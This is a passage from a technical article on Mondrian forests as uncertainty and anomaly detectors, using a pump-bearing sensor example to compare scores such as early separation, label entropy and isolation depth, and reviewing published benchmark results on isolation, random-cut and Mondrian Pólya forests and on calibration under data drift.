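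The constants are set so that the prior has the training targets' mean and variance. A very distant input gets a prediction close to that prior, so the variance has a ceiling however far away the input is. scikit-garden's *Intuition behind Mondrian Trees*, a tutorial, describes the same limit for a simpler model that stores the mean and variance of the training targets at each node. The 2016 paper proposed this simpler model because updating it takes order log n work for the nth point, while the exact calculation takes order n.

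### How far is far?

The separation probability at a given node varies from tree to tree because Δ is random. With an infinite lifetime, Δ at a node that the program cuts has an exponential distribution with rate L. The chance of no separation, averaged over Δ, is:

∫₀^∞ L exp(−LΔ) × exp(−ηΔ) dΔ = L / (L + η)

The average separation probability is therefore η/(L + η). Balog's competing clocks give the same result. One clock, with rate L, times a cut in the box, and another, with rate η, times a cut in the margin. The input separates if the margin's clock rings first.

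In *Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection On Streams*, Guha, Mishra and colleagues (2016) arrive at this probability without using times. Their trees choose cuts by the same rule as Mondrian trees. To insert a point, the program stretches the box to include it and draws a cut uniformly along the box's sides, whose lengths sum to L + η. If the cut falls in the margin, it separates the new point from the box's existing points. Otherwise, the program discards that cut and uses the existing one.

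If two features each run from 0 to 1, the root's data box is a unit square and L = 2:

| η | Average separation probability at the root |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 |

The prediction therefore returns to the prior slowly, and distance matters only relative to the size of the box. With all 2,000 of the pump's readings, the root's box is a unit square. The reading at −50 °C is 90 degrees below the coldest training reading, so η = 1.80, and it separates at the root with an average probability of only 0.47. That probability would be 0.76 at absolute zero, and reaching 0.90 would require a reading of −860 °C.

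The reading can also separate below the root, where the boxes are smaller. If each cut halved one side of the box, L would fall from 2 to 1.5 and then to 1. The average separation probabilities would be 0.47, 0.55 and 0.64, and the first three branches would carry 91% of the weight. An input 0.5 outside a box with L = 0.1 has an average separation probability of 0.83, the same as an input 10 outside the unit square.

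Individual trees can differ widely from these averages. When η equals L, the separation probability in a single tree is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so even an average over 100 trees has a standard error of about 0.03. A monitor that uses only the weights could avoid this variation by replacing the exponential formula with η/(L + η) at every cut node. All trees would then give the same probability at the root. This works because, with an infinite lifetime, the waits at different nodes are independent of one another and of the cut locations.

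### Why the timing matters

With an infinite lifetime, knowing that an input separated gives almost no information. Any input outside its leaf's data box must separate by the time it reaches the leaf, whether it lies 0.001 or 1,000 units outside. In a fully grown tree, most leaf boxes are single points, and a new input that reaches one of these leaves separates unless it exactly matches that point.

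How early a new reading separates helps show how unfamiliar it is. An ordinary reading usually lies inside the root's box, where it can't separate. Further down, it may lie 0.01 outside a node's box, where its average separation probability is 1% if L = 1 and reaches 50% only once L has shrunk to 0.01. The broken thermometer's reading, by contrast, has roughly even odds of separating at the root. Guha and colleagues prove a related result for their trees: the more empty space surrounds a point, the closer to the root the trees are expected to isolate it.

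We can also measure how early a reading separates by the time of separation. In the five-reading tree, η was the same at every node on the path because all three boxes have the same lower temperature limit. When η is constant along the path, the time of separation has an exponential distribution with rate η. Its average is 0.53 for the reading at −50 °C and 5 for the reading at 35 °C.

A finite lifetime changes this, because some inputs then reach the end of the process without separating. With the same constant η and a lifetime of 1, the reading at 35 °C would have an 18% probability of separating, and the reading at −50 °C would have an 85% probability. The total separation probability would then be informative only if the lifetime suited the data.

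A score based only on depth can miss how far a point is from the training data if the program doesn't check the data boxes. *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (Ma, Ghojogh and colleagues, 2020) grows Mondrian trees without labels and scores a point by the average number of steps from the root to its leaf. Fewer steps mean a more anomalous point. In batch use, the method only follows the cuts, as an ordinary tree would, so readings of −50 °C and −5,000 °C take the same path and get the same score. The online version avoids this by inserting each new point into the trees before scoring it.

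### A gap inside a paused node

Suppose the pump's motor is designed to run at two speeds, and a sensor measures its speed on a scale from 0 to 1. Healthy pumps give readings of 0 to 0.1 at the slow speed and 0.9 to 1 at the fast speed. A faulty controller then runs the motor at 0.5.

If a node contains both groups and no worn bearings, the program pauses it. Its data box stores only the outer limits, 0 and 1, so the tree has no record that the middle is empty. The reading at 0.5 falls inside the box and has η = 0, so it can't separate, and the tree returns "healthy" with 100% probability.

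Without pausing, the program keeps cutting, and the first cut has an 80% chance of landing in the gap. If it lands in one of the groups instead, it trims that group, which makes the next cut more likely to land in the gap. Once a cut lands there, the two groups have separate boxes, each at most 0.1 long. The reading at 0.5 is 0.4 outside the box on its side of the cut, so its average separation probability there is at least 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4), or 80%. If it doesn't separate at that node, it has further chances at the smaller boxes below.

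The scikit-garden tutorial shows the same effect in a regression tree fitted to ten points on a sine curve. The weights one level below the root are zero inside the two data boxes, with a small spike in the thin strip between them.

A finite lifetime can leave the gap uncut even without pausing. Balog proves that, along a single feature, the number of cuts in an interval follows a Poisson distribution with mean equal to the lifetime times the interval's length. The chance that a gap of 0.8 has no cut is therefore 45% with a lifetime of 1 and 2% with a lifetime of 5.

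Removing pausing restores the separation but barely changes the predicted label, because the nearby training points on both sides of the gap are all healthy and the new branch is nearly certain to be labeled "healthy". A score based only on the predicted label would still miss the fault, so the monitor would have to use the weights. If the slow group were healthy and the fast group worn, about half the trees would place the reading with each group. The forest's average would then be near 50%, and the label would also show the problem.

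Pausing is the default in scikit-garden. According to its documentation, nodes expand until all leaves are pure (each has only one label), unless the user sets a maximum depth or the node has too few samples. None of the listed parameters turns this off. For a monitor that doesn't need labels, a possible workaround is to train the package's regression forest with each reading's row number as its target. No two targets would match, so the program should keep cutting until every reading has its own leaf.

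Growing the trees fully takes more memory, but a monitor can limit this by training each tree on a sample. Ma and colleagues suggest 256 points per tree, the number used in isolation forests, an earlier method that also detects anomalies with random cuts. However, a smaller sample leaves wider spaces between training points, so ordinary inputs also separate earlier.

*Interpretable Anomaly Detection with Mondrian Pólya Forests on Data Streams* (Dickens, Meissner and colleagues, 2020) deals with empty space more directly. They object that a Mondrian tree discards information about regions without data. After each cut, their method uses a "pseudosplit" to divide each side again, into the data box and the empty remainder. It estimates each part's probability from its volume and the number of training points in it. If a cut fell at 0.6 on the speed sensor, the left side would divide into a data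 box from 0 to 0.1 and an empty region from 0.1 to 0.6. The reading at 0.5 would fall in the empty region and get a low probability density. The method needs extra parameters at each node but no extra cuts.

### One bad training value

A technician types a temperature of 50.40 °C without the decimal point, so 5,040 °C enters the training data. The other temperatures run from 40 to 90 °C. If the engineer scales by that range, the ordinary temperatures run from 0 to 1 and the bad value sits at 100. Vibration also runs from 0 to 1. A new reading of 140 °C scales to 2, which is 1 outside the ordinary data. Without the bad value, the two ranges would add up to 2, and the reading's average separation probability at the root would be 1/(2 + 1), or 0.33.

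With the bad value, the root's box is 100 long in temperature, and the new reading at 140 °C lies inside it, so it can't separate at the root. But the first cut isolates the bad value 98% of the time, because L = 101 and 99 of those units lie between the ordinary temperatures and the bad one. In nearly all these cases, the new reading stays on the side with the ordinary data, where the box is a unit square again and the separation probability is back to 0.33, one level lower than before.

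Scaling by the full range (min-max scaling) prevents this recovery. The bad value sets the maximum, so it scales to 1 and the ordinary temperatures fall between 0 and 0.01. The reading at 140 °C scales to 0.02. After a cut isolates the bad value, the ordinary data's box measures 0.01 by about 1, and the reading lies 0.01 outside it. The average separation probability is 0.01/(1.01 + 0.01), or about 0.01. The probability would return to 0.33 only for a reading about 50 times the ordinary temperature range outside the data, at roughly 2,600 °C.

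The bad value is also harder to isolate after min-max scaling. The first cut falls on vibration half the time, and one side of the cut then contains the bad temperature. If all the bearings on that side are healthy, the program pauses the node, and its data box covers every temperature up to 5,040 °C. A reading of 140 °C or 2,000 °C on that side then has η = 0, and that tree predicts "healthy" with 100% probability.

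Isolation forests don't have this problem with scaling, because they choose each cut's feature with equal probability, whatever its range. Guha and colleagues count this as an advantage, but they also show that the same rule wastes cuts when most features are irrelevant. With a Mondrian forest, an engineer can avoid the problem by removing impossible values before training. If the engineer also scales by the middle 98% of the data, any remaining bad value stays far from the rest, so an early cut can isolate it.

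## Choosing the score that triggers abstention or an alarm

A Mondrian forest produces several scores that could trigger abstention or an alarm. Some rise where the classes overlap, and others rise where training data is missing. Label entropy rises reliably where the classes overlap, but only sometimes where training data is missing. An example with one feature can show this exactly.

### Six scores on five readings

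Suppose the pump has only its temperature sensor and the team has ten labelled readings. The healthy bearings ran at 40, 46, 52, 58 and 64 °C, and the worn ones at 66, 72, 78, 84 and 90 °C. The program scales this range to run from 0 to 1 and keeps cutting, without pausing, until every reading has its own leaf. Each node predicts the mix of labels among its training readings, and an input that branches off gets the mix of the node it left. The candidate scores are:

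- Highest class probability, the forest's confidence in the label it returns. A low value is suspicious.
- Label entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each class. With two classes it runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (evenly split).
- Disagreement between trees, measured here as the standard deviation across trees of the probability of "healthy".
- Early separation, the probability that the input has branched off by a fixed time t. The program walks down each tree as it does for a prediction, but ignores everything after t. Here t = 1.
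- Depth of isolation, the average number of cuts between the root and the input's leaf. A low value is suspicious. The program can either follow the existing cuts or insert the input as a new training point and then count.
- Estimated density, the amount of training data near the input. A count of training readings within 10 °C stands in for it here.

The values below are averages over all possible trees.

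| Reading | Highest class probability | Label entropy | Disagreement | Separated by time 1 | Depth, following cuts | Depth, after insertion | Readings within 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 °C | 99% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 65 °C | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.04% | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 20 °C | 81% | 0.69 | 0.05 | 33% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| −50 °C | 64% | 0.94 | 0.05 | 83% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
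| −5,000 °C | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

Label entropy makes 65 °C look more suspicious than −50 °C, even though there are training readings one degree either side of 65 °C. An operator who had only the entropy couldn't tell whether to order an oil sample or a new cable. The highest class probability has the same problem, because with two classes it ranks inputs from most to least uncertain in the same order as entropy. With three classes the order can differ. For example, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have an entropy of 1 bit, while 50%, 25% and 25% have the same maximum but an entropy of 1.5 bits. The highest class probability is easier to use for abstention, because in a well-calibrated forest it is the chance that the predicted label is right.

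Disagreement between trees detects the ambiguous reading and almost nothing else. At 65 °C, each tree gives "healthy" either 100% or 0%, depending on which side of the reading its cut fell. At −5,000 °C, the trees agree because they all return nearly the same 50–50 mix. The table uses average separation probabilities. If each tree used its own split times, disagreement at −50 °C would be larger, but it would still vanish further out. Larger leaves would also reduce disagreement. With at least ten readings in every leaf and plenty of data, each tree would give about 50% in the overlap, so disagreement would fall even though the reading was just as ambiguous.

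Ordinary random forests need a separate novelty score for a similar reason. Merilinna (2023), in *Advanced Uncertainty Quantification and Novelty Detection for Random Forest Models*, divides a forest's uncertainty into variance within leaves and variance between trees. Merilinna fits a linear model in each leaf so that trees can extrapolate differently outside the data, but still adds a measure of the input's distance from the leaf's training points, relative to their spread.

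Early separation is close to zero for both familiar readings, ambiguous or not, and rises steadily with distance. It doesn't use the labels.

*Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for a single feature that gives the exact depth in this example. Each gap between neighbouring training points adds to the depth its length divided by the distance from the point being scored to the gap's far end. For the training reading at 40 °C, the sum is 6/6 + 6/12 + 6/18 and so on, or 2.8. The result is for isolation forests, but a fully grown Mondrian tree makes the same cuts when there is only one feature. Following existing cuts gives all three cold readings the same depth as the 40 °C training reading, while insertion ranks them by distance.

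The crude density is zero for all three cold readings. It can't rank them, but an alarm doesn't need it to.

### Two inputs that label entropy misses

Healthy pumps have an outlet pressure of either 0.5–0.6 or 0.9–1, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the position of a valve. Worn pumps have a pressure of 0–0.1. The training data has 100 evenly spaced readings in each of these three ranges. The valve then jams halfway, and the gauge reads 0.75.

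The nearest groups on both sides are healthy, so in nearly every tree the reading branches off from a node that contains only healthy pumps. The forest gives "healthy" a probability of 98%, and the entropy is 0.14 bits. Early separation by time 10 is 60%, compared with less than 0.01% for a typical reading inside one of the groups.

By time 1, however, the jammed valve's early separation is only 2%, because cuts must fall on both sides of the reading to isolate it. Using a later time reveals smaller gaps but also separates more ordinary inputs. In the ten-reading temperature example, the ordinary reading at 49 °C would have a 20% chance of separating by time 10. The right time depends on the density of the training data, so an engineer should try several on ordinary readings held back from training.

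Depth is also less sensitive to gaps inside the data. After insertion, the jammed valve's reading has an average depth of 3.8. A reading of 1.15 is just as far from its nearest neighbour but lies beyond the edge of the data, and its average depth is 2.7. The outermost training reading has a depth of 6.7. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that isolation forests are less sensitive to anomalies in the middle of the data than a method based on distance to the nearest neighbours.

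Class imbalance causes the second failure. Suppose 95% of the 2,000 bearings were healthy, and nodes use raw class frequencies. A reading of −5,000 °C from a broken thermometer branches off at the root of almost every tree, so the forest predicts "healthy" with 95% confidence. The entropy of that prediction is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits, while an ordinary reading from a region where 30% of bearings were worn has an entropy of 0.88 bits. A threshold low enough to flag the −5,000 °C reading would also flag every reading to which the forest gives a 5% to 95% chance of coming from a worn bearing.

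The label can change as a reading moves further from the training data. Just above the hottest training readings, most trees predict "worn". As the temperature rises, more of the weight moves to the root's mix, and the entropy climbs to 1 bit. Beyond that point, the label changes to "healthy" and the entropy falls back towards 0.29. If a short circuit sent the thermometer's reading to 5,000 °C, the forest would label it "healthy" with high confidence.

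The original label model avoids this because it returns to equal shares far from the data. Giving each worn reading 19 times the weight of a healthy one also solves the problem, but it changes the predictions where the classes overlap. Early separation needs no correction because it doesn't depend on class frequencies.

### Isolation Mondrian forests

Several anomaly detectors use the same kind of partition without the labels. Ma and colleagues score a point as 2^(−d/c), where d is its average depth in their Mondrian trees and c is the depth expected given the size of the dataset. A point with average depth c scores 0.5, and shallower points score higher.

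They compared this method with ordinary isolation forests on eight public datasets. These are the AUROCs on the held-out portions:

| Dataset | Features | Isolation Mondrian forest | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 30 | 0.863 | 0.788 |
| Pima | 8 | 0.637 | 0.680 |
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.954 | 0.979 |
| Satellite | 36 | 0.737 | 0.701 |
| Optdigits | 64 | 0.730 | 0.684 |
| Ionosphere | 33 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
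| Wine | 13 | 0.997 | 0.761 |
| SMTP | 3 | 0.851 | 0.894 |

The Mondrian version and the isolation forest each won on four of the eight datasets. Ma and colleagues write that theirs was better on most datasets, which is true of the training data, where it won on five. The difference was large only on Wine, but that dataset has just 129 rows. The Mondrian version was also slower. On SMTP, the largest dataset, it took 69 seconds to train, compared with 4 for the isolation forest.

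The online version leaves each scored point in the trees, so a deployed monitor would gradually stop flagging readings from a broken thermometer. The program should therefore remove each point after scoring it, or score it without changing the trees.

### Robust random cut forests

Guha and colleagues show that deleting a point, along with the cut that isolated it, leaves a tree with the same distribution as one that never contained the point. The deletion moves every point on the other side of that cut up one level, and their score, "displacement", is the average number of points that move. If the cut at the root of a tree separates the broken thermometer's reading from 256 others, removing it moves all 256, whereas removing an ordinary reading might move one or two.

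Two nearly identical faulty readings would not stand out, because removing one would move only the other, giving each a displacement of 1. The final score, "collusive displacement", therefore also accounts for removing groups of points. It divides the number of points that move by the size of the group and takes the largest result. Removing both faulty readings would move 256 points, so each would score 128.

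Choosing features in proportion to side length helped most in an artificial test with 30 features. One feature had 1,000 points near −5, another 1,000 near 5 and ten anomalies near 0. The other 29 contained only slight noise. In each of ten trials, an isolation forest scored between 48 and 430 other points at least as high as the highest-scoring anomaly. With collusive displacement, all ten anomalies usually ranked among the top 20 points.

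This advantage depends on the features' original units. The useful feature spans about 10 and each noisy one about 0.07, so roughly 83% of the random cut forest's first cuts fall on the useful feature, compared with 3% in an isolation forest. If every feature were first scaled to run from 0 to 1, the random cut forest's share would also drop to about 3%.

Guha and colleagues looked for holidays and a blizzard in New York taxi records. Each input was a window of 48 half-hourly passenger counts. With 256 points per tree, 87% of the random cut forest's alarms were correct, compared with 42% of the isolation forest's. The random cut forest also detected more of the anomalous half-hours (44% versus 37%) and had a higher AUROC (0.86 versus 0.83). In a test with larger samples, it took about 7 hours on average to detect an event, while the isolation forest took 11.

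The result does not carry over well to other setups. Dickens and colleagues also used New York taxi data, but with windows of ten counts and labels that mark whole intervals as anomalous. Their AUROC was 0.537 for the random cut forest and 0.546 for the isolation forest. Data preparation probably mattered far more than the choice of detector.

*Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021) compared depth and collusive displacement as scores on random cut trees. Depth had the higher AUROC on the Arrhythmia, Pima and SpamBase datasets. On SpamBase, the AUROC was 0.726 with depth and 0.577 with collusive displacement, while an ordinary isolation forest reached 0.636. Changing the score therefore made more difference on SpamBase than changing the kind of tree.

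### Mondrian Pólya forests

Dickens and colleagues start with a probability of 1 at the root and divide it at each cut and at each pseudosplit between a data box and the empty space around it. The shares depend on volume and the number of training points, and volume matters less as data accumulates.

In their worked example, the first cut divides a square in half, with three points on one side and one on the other. The side with three points gets (0.5 + 3)/(1 + 4) = 70% of the probability, where 0.5 is its share of the volume. Its data box fills 64% of the side. The empty remainder still gets about 21% of the side's probability, or 14% of the total, because three points are weak evidence that it is really empty. With 3,000 points in the box, the remainder's share would be close to zero.

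A point's score is the probability of the leaf it falls in, averaged over the trees. The method doesn't divide this probability by the leaf's volume, so that a few poor trees can't distort the average. The threshold is therefore also a probability, which should make the score easier to interpret.

The model covers only a domain fixed in advance, which in the published procedure is the box around the training data. This domain includes a jammed valve at 0.75 but not a temperature of −50 °C. A monitor would need either a wider domain, perhaps the sensor's physical limits, or a separate range check.

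The experiments covered 40 datasets and two versions of the method. The streaming version uses Mondrian trees and can add or delete points. The batch version cuts the whole space, including empty regions. A few of the AUROCs show how widely the results varied:

| Dataset | Batch Mondrian Pólya | Streaming Mondrian Pólya | Random cut forest | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.744 | 0.805 |
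| CPU use | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.786 | 0.818 |
| Wine | 0.951 | 0.882 | 0.962 | 0.746 |
| Forest cover | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.674 | 0.910 |
| Shuttle | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.909 | 0.997 |

Across all 40 datasets, the streaming version beat the isolation forest on 18, lost on 21 and tied on one. The batch version won on 17, lost on 21 and tied on two. The random cut forest won on only 11. In the paper's statistical tests on 12 of the datasets, the isolation forest significantly outperformed both the streaming version and the random cut forest.

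On Shuttle, both Mondrian Pólya versions did no better than chance. The researchers left its features in their original units because they rescaled only datasets with 50 or more features. The lack of rescaling can't fully explain the result, because the random cut forest also cuts features with wider ranges more often and still reached 0.909.

Some of the wins may also reflect a weak baseline. Dickens and colleagues' isolation forest scored 0.805 on Thyroid, well below the 0.979 that Ma and colleagues measured for the same method and the 0.980 that Cortes (2021) reports in *Isolation forests*. But on WBC, Ma and colleagues' isolation forest scored only 0.788, while Dickens and colleagues' reached 0.941. The experiments used different settings and data splits, but gaps this large make any single win hard to trust.

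Cortes shows how much a density score depends on the way it handles volume. He calculated several scores from identical isolation trees on 17 datasets. One divided the number of points in a leaf by the leaf's full volume, the product of all its side lengths. On Musk, which has 166 features, its AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.999 for depth. Another density score used only the range of the feature being cut. If a cut halves that range but leaves 1% of the points on one side, that side's density falls by a factor of 50. This score matched depth on Musk, did better on Satellite (0.85 against 0.70) and did worse on forest cover (0.57 against 0.87). Averaged over all the datasets, it was about as good as depth.

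### What these tests leave open

The three projects tested their detectors on finding labelled anomalies in a dataset, not on guarding a classifier. They often trained the forests on data that included some of those anomalies, whereas a classifier's guard is normally trained only on ordinary inputs and must then flag faults it has never encountered. In some of the datasets, the "anomalies" are just the smaller class. In Pima, for example, they are the 35% of patients who have diabetes, whom a medical classifier should label rather than refuse. The projects also didn't measure whether flags coincided with a classifier's mistakes.

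Newer comparisons don't settle the matter because they leave out these detectors. *Robust Isolation Forest using Soft Sparse Random Projection and Valley Emphasis Method* (2025) compares nine detectors, seven of them isolation forest variants and none of them Mondrian methods. *Randomized PCA Forest for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2025) found that the isolation forest was the fastest method tested but had mediocre AUROC.

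In October 2026, Szalai and Horváth introduced *RIFT*, which extends the exact formula for isolation depth to several features. It joins the training points into the shortest possible network and adds up each link's length divided by its distance from the input. On ADBench, a standard collection of anomaly-detection datasets, RIFT was about as accurate as an isolation forest, a 2008 method that is still hard to beat. A version of RIFT that averages many small networks varied much less from run to run.

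Axis-aligned cuts may limit all of these forests. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) replaced them with slanted ones and raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.999 on a single round cluster, and from 0.869 to 0.999 on a pair of clusters. A Mondrian tree's data boxes don't obviously solve this problem. In a similar single-cluster test by Dickens and colleagues, the isolation forest, the random cut forest and both Mondrian Pólya versions all scored between 0.963 and 0.972.

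### Which score to use

If the Mondrian forest is itself the classifier, the system should use early separation to detect unfamiliar inputs and the highest class probability to detect ambiguous ones. It should check early separation first, because a label's probability means little when the input is far from the training data. In the temperature example, suppose the system treats a reading as unfamiliar if early separation exceeds 20%, and otherwise as ambiguous if the highest class probability is below 80%. It would then refer the three cold readings to someone who can check the cable, request an oil sample for the 65 °C reading, and label the 49 °C reading "healthy".

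If a package returns only class probabilities, label entropy is the best available flag, provided that the classes are balanced or the label model reverts to equal class probabilities far from the data. It will still miss unfamiliar inputs that fall in gaps within a single class.

If the forest runs as a monitor beside another classifier, early separation from unpaused trees is enough to flag unfamiliar inputs. If the system should also abstain on ambiguous inputs, it needs a second score for ambiguity. The classifier's own confidence is a better choice for this than the forest's, since the decision to abstain concerns the classifier's label. If the system only has to raise an alarm about faulty sensors, an ambiguity score would just add extra alarms.

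If a package doesn't give access to split times, a random cut forest is a reasonable substitute. Neither collusive displacement nor depth after insertion is reliably better, so the two are worth comparing. A density score is worth trying when there are only a few features and the likely faults fall in gaps between groups of ordinary readings. Disagreement between trees shouldn't trigger an alarm about unfamiliar inputs.

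Whichever score the engineer prefers, it makes sense to run an ordinary isolation forest on the same test faults. An isolation forest is quick to set up, and if it detects just as many faults, the Mondrian forest is worth using only if it has some other advantage, such as also supplying the label.

When a system uses two scores, each should have its own threshold. If one flags 2% of ordinary inputs and the other 3%, together they flag at most 5%. Averaging the scores would leave only one threshold to set, but a reading of −50 °C that the classifier confidently labels "healthy" could then get a middling average and go unflagged.

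## What experiments show about uncertainty away from the data

No one appears to have published a result for a Mondrian forest on a standard OOD detection benchmark. The anomaly-detection tests by Ma and colleagues and Dickens and colleagues come closest, but they did not involve a classifier, and the 2014 paper measured only accuracy. Three studies examined the uncertainty of supervised forests, two in regression and one in a robot's object classifier. They suggest that uncertainty rises outside the training data when there are few features, and that it tends to be higher where the model is wrong. None of the three measured a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

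### Regions without training data

The simplest test had two features. Expectation propagation is a method of approximate statistical inference in which the parts of a model exchange messages, some of which are slow to calculate. A forest can learn to predict those messages, as long as it abstains when it is too uncertain and the program does the slow calculation instead.

In their 2016 paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained three forests of 25 trees each on a simplified version of this task: a Mondrian forest, Breiman's standard random forest, and extremely randomized trees (ERT), which choose among cuts at random positions. They tested the forests on two sets of inputs that extended into regions without training data.

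All three forests had similar errors, but their uncertainty differed. The Mondrian forest's variance was low where the training data was, with the first feature between −5 and 5, and rose smoothly on either side. It was also higher on the test set that resembled the training data less. The random forest's variance stayed low even where it had no training data. ERT was less overconfident than the random forest, but its variance rose and fell unevenly.

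The paper shows this in plots from a single run and gives no AUROC. It also calculated variance differently across the forests. For the two ordinary forests, it used only the spread between the trees' predictions, which can vanish far from the data. The Mondrian forest's variance also included the spread within each tree. Adding the spread of targets within each leaf would have raised the ordinary forests' variance, but it would still have stopped changing beyond the last cut.

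This result applies only partly to a classifier, because label entropy can stay low when an input branches off from a node with only one class. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using early separation as a score than for using label entropy.

The same paper includes an indirect test with up to six features. Bayesian optimization looks for the maximum of a function that is slow to evaluate by trying inputs where a model's prediction is either high or uncertain. If the model's uncertainty is too low in an unexplored region, the optimizer may never try it. On two artificial functions with two and six features, optimization with a Mondrian forest reached −0.400 and 3.247 after 200 trials, close to the true maxima of −0.398 and 3.322. SMAC, an optimizer built on Breiman's random forest, reached −0.655 and 2.977. But the SMAC results came from an earlier study, and SMAC chooses its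 trials by a different rule, so better uncertainty estimates may not explain the whole difference.

Scillitoe, Seshadri and Girolami (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-driven Turbulence Modelling with Mondrian Forests*, held out whole physical situations, which is closer to installing a monitor at a new plant. Their data were about 25,000 points from simulations of ten turbulent flows. The forest used 12 features to predict a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly the turbulence favours some directions over others.

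One held-out flow ran through a channel that narrows and then widens. When the researchers trained the forest on only two other flows, its predictions were least accurate near the middle of the channel, where its uncertainty was also large. When they added the remaining flows, including the same channel at other Reynolds numbers (a measure of how turbulent a flow is), both the errors and the uncertainty fell. Plots of the most important features support the explanation that a point in the middle of the channel lay outside the first training set and that the larger set covered it better.

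A harder test used a flow over a series of hills, where the fluid separates from the surface behind each crest. The researchers trained the forest only on flows through straight ducts, where the fluid does not separate. Close to the lower wall, the forest was accurate and had narrow uncertainty bounds. Further from the wall, both the errors and the uncertainty grew. An unfamiliar situation can evidently contain many inputs that the model handles well, so flagging every input from a new site would often be a mistake.

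### Calibration when the data drifts

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also predicted flight delays from eight features: aircraft age, distance, time in the air, departure time, arrival time, day of the week, day of the month and month. They trained on the first 700,000, 2 million or 5 million records and tested on the next 100,000. They used only 10 trees per forest and, for comparison, quoted published results for the robust Bayesian committee machine, which approximates a Gaussian process by combining models trained on parts of the data.

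The table gives two measures, and lower is better for both. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far off the predictions were. The negative log predictive density (NLPD) is the negative logarithm of the probability density the model gave to the true delay, averaged over the test flights. It penalizes predicted distributions that are too narrow or too wide.

| Method | RMSE, 700,000 | RMSE, 2 million | RMSE, 5 million | NLPD, 700,000 | NLPD, 2 million | NLPD, 5 million |
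|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondrian forest | 26.6 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 4.89 | 4.97 | 6.91 |
| Breiman's random forest | 24.1 | 27.3 | 39.5 | 5.06 | 5.19 | 6.90 |
| ERT | 24.3 | 28.0 | 38.4 | 6.22 | 6.16 | 8.41 |
| Bayesian committee machine | 27.1 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

The Mondrian forest had the best NLPD on the two smaller sets and tied with the random forest on the largest, although its predictions were the least accurate of the three forests on every set. Errors rose for every method as the training data grew, when they should have fallen. The researchers suspected that delays had changed over time, so they shuffled the records to make the training and test flights come from the same period, and trained again on 5 million. The RMSE of all the forests fell to between 31 and 34.

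They also checked calibration by counting how many delays fell inside each model's prediction intervals. A 90% interval should contain 90% of them.

| Method | 50% interval, 700,000 | 50% interval, 2 million | 50% interval, 5 million | 90% interval, 700,000 | 90% interval, 2 million | 90% interval, 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondrian forest | 52% | 47% | 44% | 90% | 91% | 83% |
| Breiman's random forest | 44% | 45% | 40% | 83% | 86% | 80% |
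| ERT | 34% | 33% | 34% | 72% | 74% | 72% |

On the 5-million set, 17% of delays fell outside the Mondrian forest's 90% interval, when only 10% should have. It was still better calibrated than the other two, but the drift made it as overconfident as the random forest was on the smallest set.

On all three sets, the Mondrian forest's NLPD is worse than it would be if the forecast kept the forest's predictions as centres but gave every flight the same bell-shaped spread, equal to the RMSE. In natural logarithms, the NLPD would then be ln(RMSE) + 1.42, which comes to 4.70, 4.80 and 5.11. Nobody knows the RMSE in advance, but even a spread of 29.5, the RMSE on the 2-million set, would have scored 5.23 on the 5-million set, compared with the forest's 6.91. By this measure, varying the uncertainty from flight to flight made the forecasts worse, probably because some very long delays fell far outside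 narrow predictions.

The paper doesn't identify what changed over time. The eight features don't include weather or airport congestion, so two flights with the same values could have very different delays. A Mondrian forest can respond to a change in the inputs, but its separation probabilities stay the same if only the relationship between inputs and labels changes. For the pump, a new grease that lets worn bearings run cool would cause this failure.

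Scillitoe and colleagues got a better result with a Mondrian forest, whose intervals were close to perfectly calibrated on both of the held-out flows they checked. Intervals for an ordinary random forest, which they calculated with a resampling method called the jackknife, were much too wide. The comparison isn't quite fair, as they acknowledge, because the jackknife estimates how much the forest's prediction would change with a different training sample, not how far the true value lies from the prediction.

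### Whether uncertainty finds the mistakes

Scillitoe and colleagues compared a forest's uncertainty with a simple distance from the training data, which might work just as well for deciding when to abstain. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the mean of the training data, taking into account each feature's spread and the correlations between features. They rescaled it from 0 to 1 according to the share of training points that lie closer to the mean.

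Many points had a large Mahalanobis distance but a small error. The Mondrian forest's uncertainty tracked its errors more closely, although a few points had large errors and low uncertainty. The paper shows this in plots and gives no correlation coefficients. It also mentions a distance based on kernel density estimation, which measures how densely the training points lie around an input, but doesn't include it in the comparison.

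The plots compare the Mahalanobis distance with a random forest's errors, but they compare the Mondrian forest's uncertainty with that forest's own errors. The Mondrian forest's uncertainty also had an advantage because it reflects how much the targets vary among nearby training points, while a distance can't detect noisy targets in a familiar region. The study therefore supports using the forest's full uncertainty to abstain from doubtful predictions, but it doesn't show that the forest is better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs.

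The closest test on a classifier is a 2016 robotics study by Narr, Triebel and Cremers, *Stream-based Active Learning for Efficient and Adaptive Classification of 3D Objects*. It compared a Mondrian forest with an online random forest, which learns from a stream of data. The forests classified cars, pedestrians, cyclists and other objects in laser scans of city traffic from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. Each object had 60 features, such as its volume and how flat or scattered its surface was.

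In these experiments, overconfidence is a classifier's average confidence when it is wrong, and underconfidence is its average uncertainty when it is right. Confidence is 1 minus uncertainty, so 1 minus underconfidence is the average confidence when the classifier is right. The table reports this value because abstention depends on the difference between average confidence when the classifier is right and when it is wrong.

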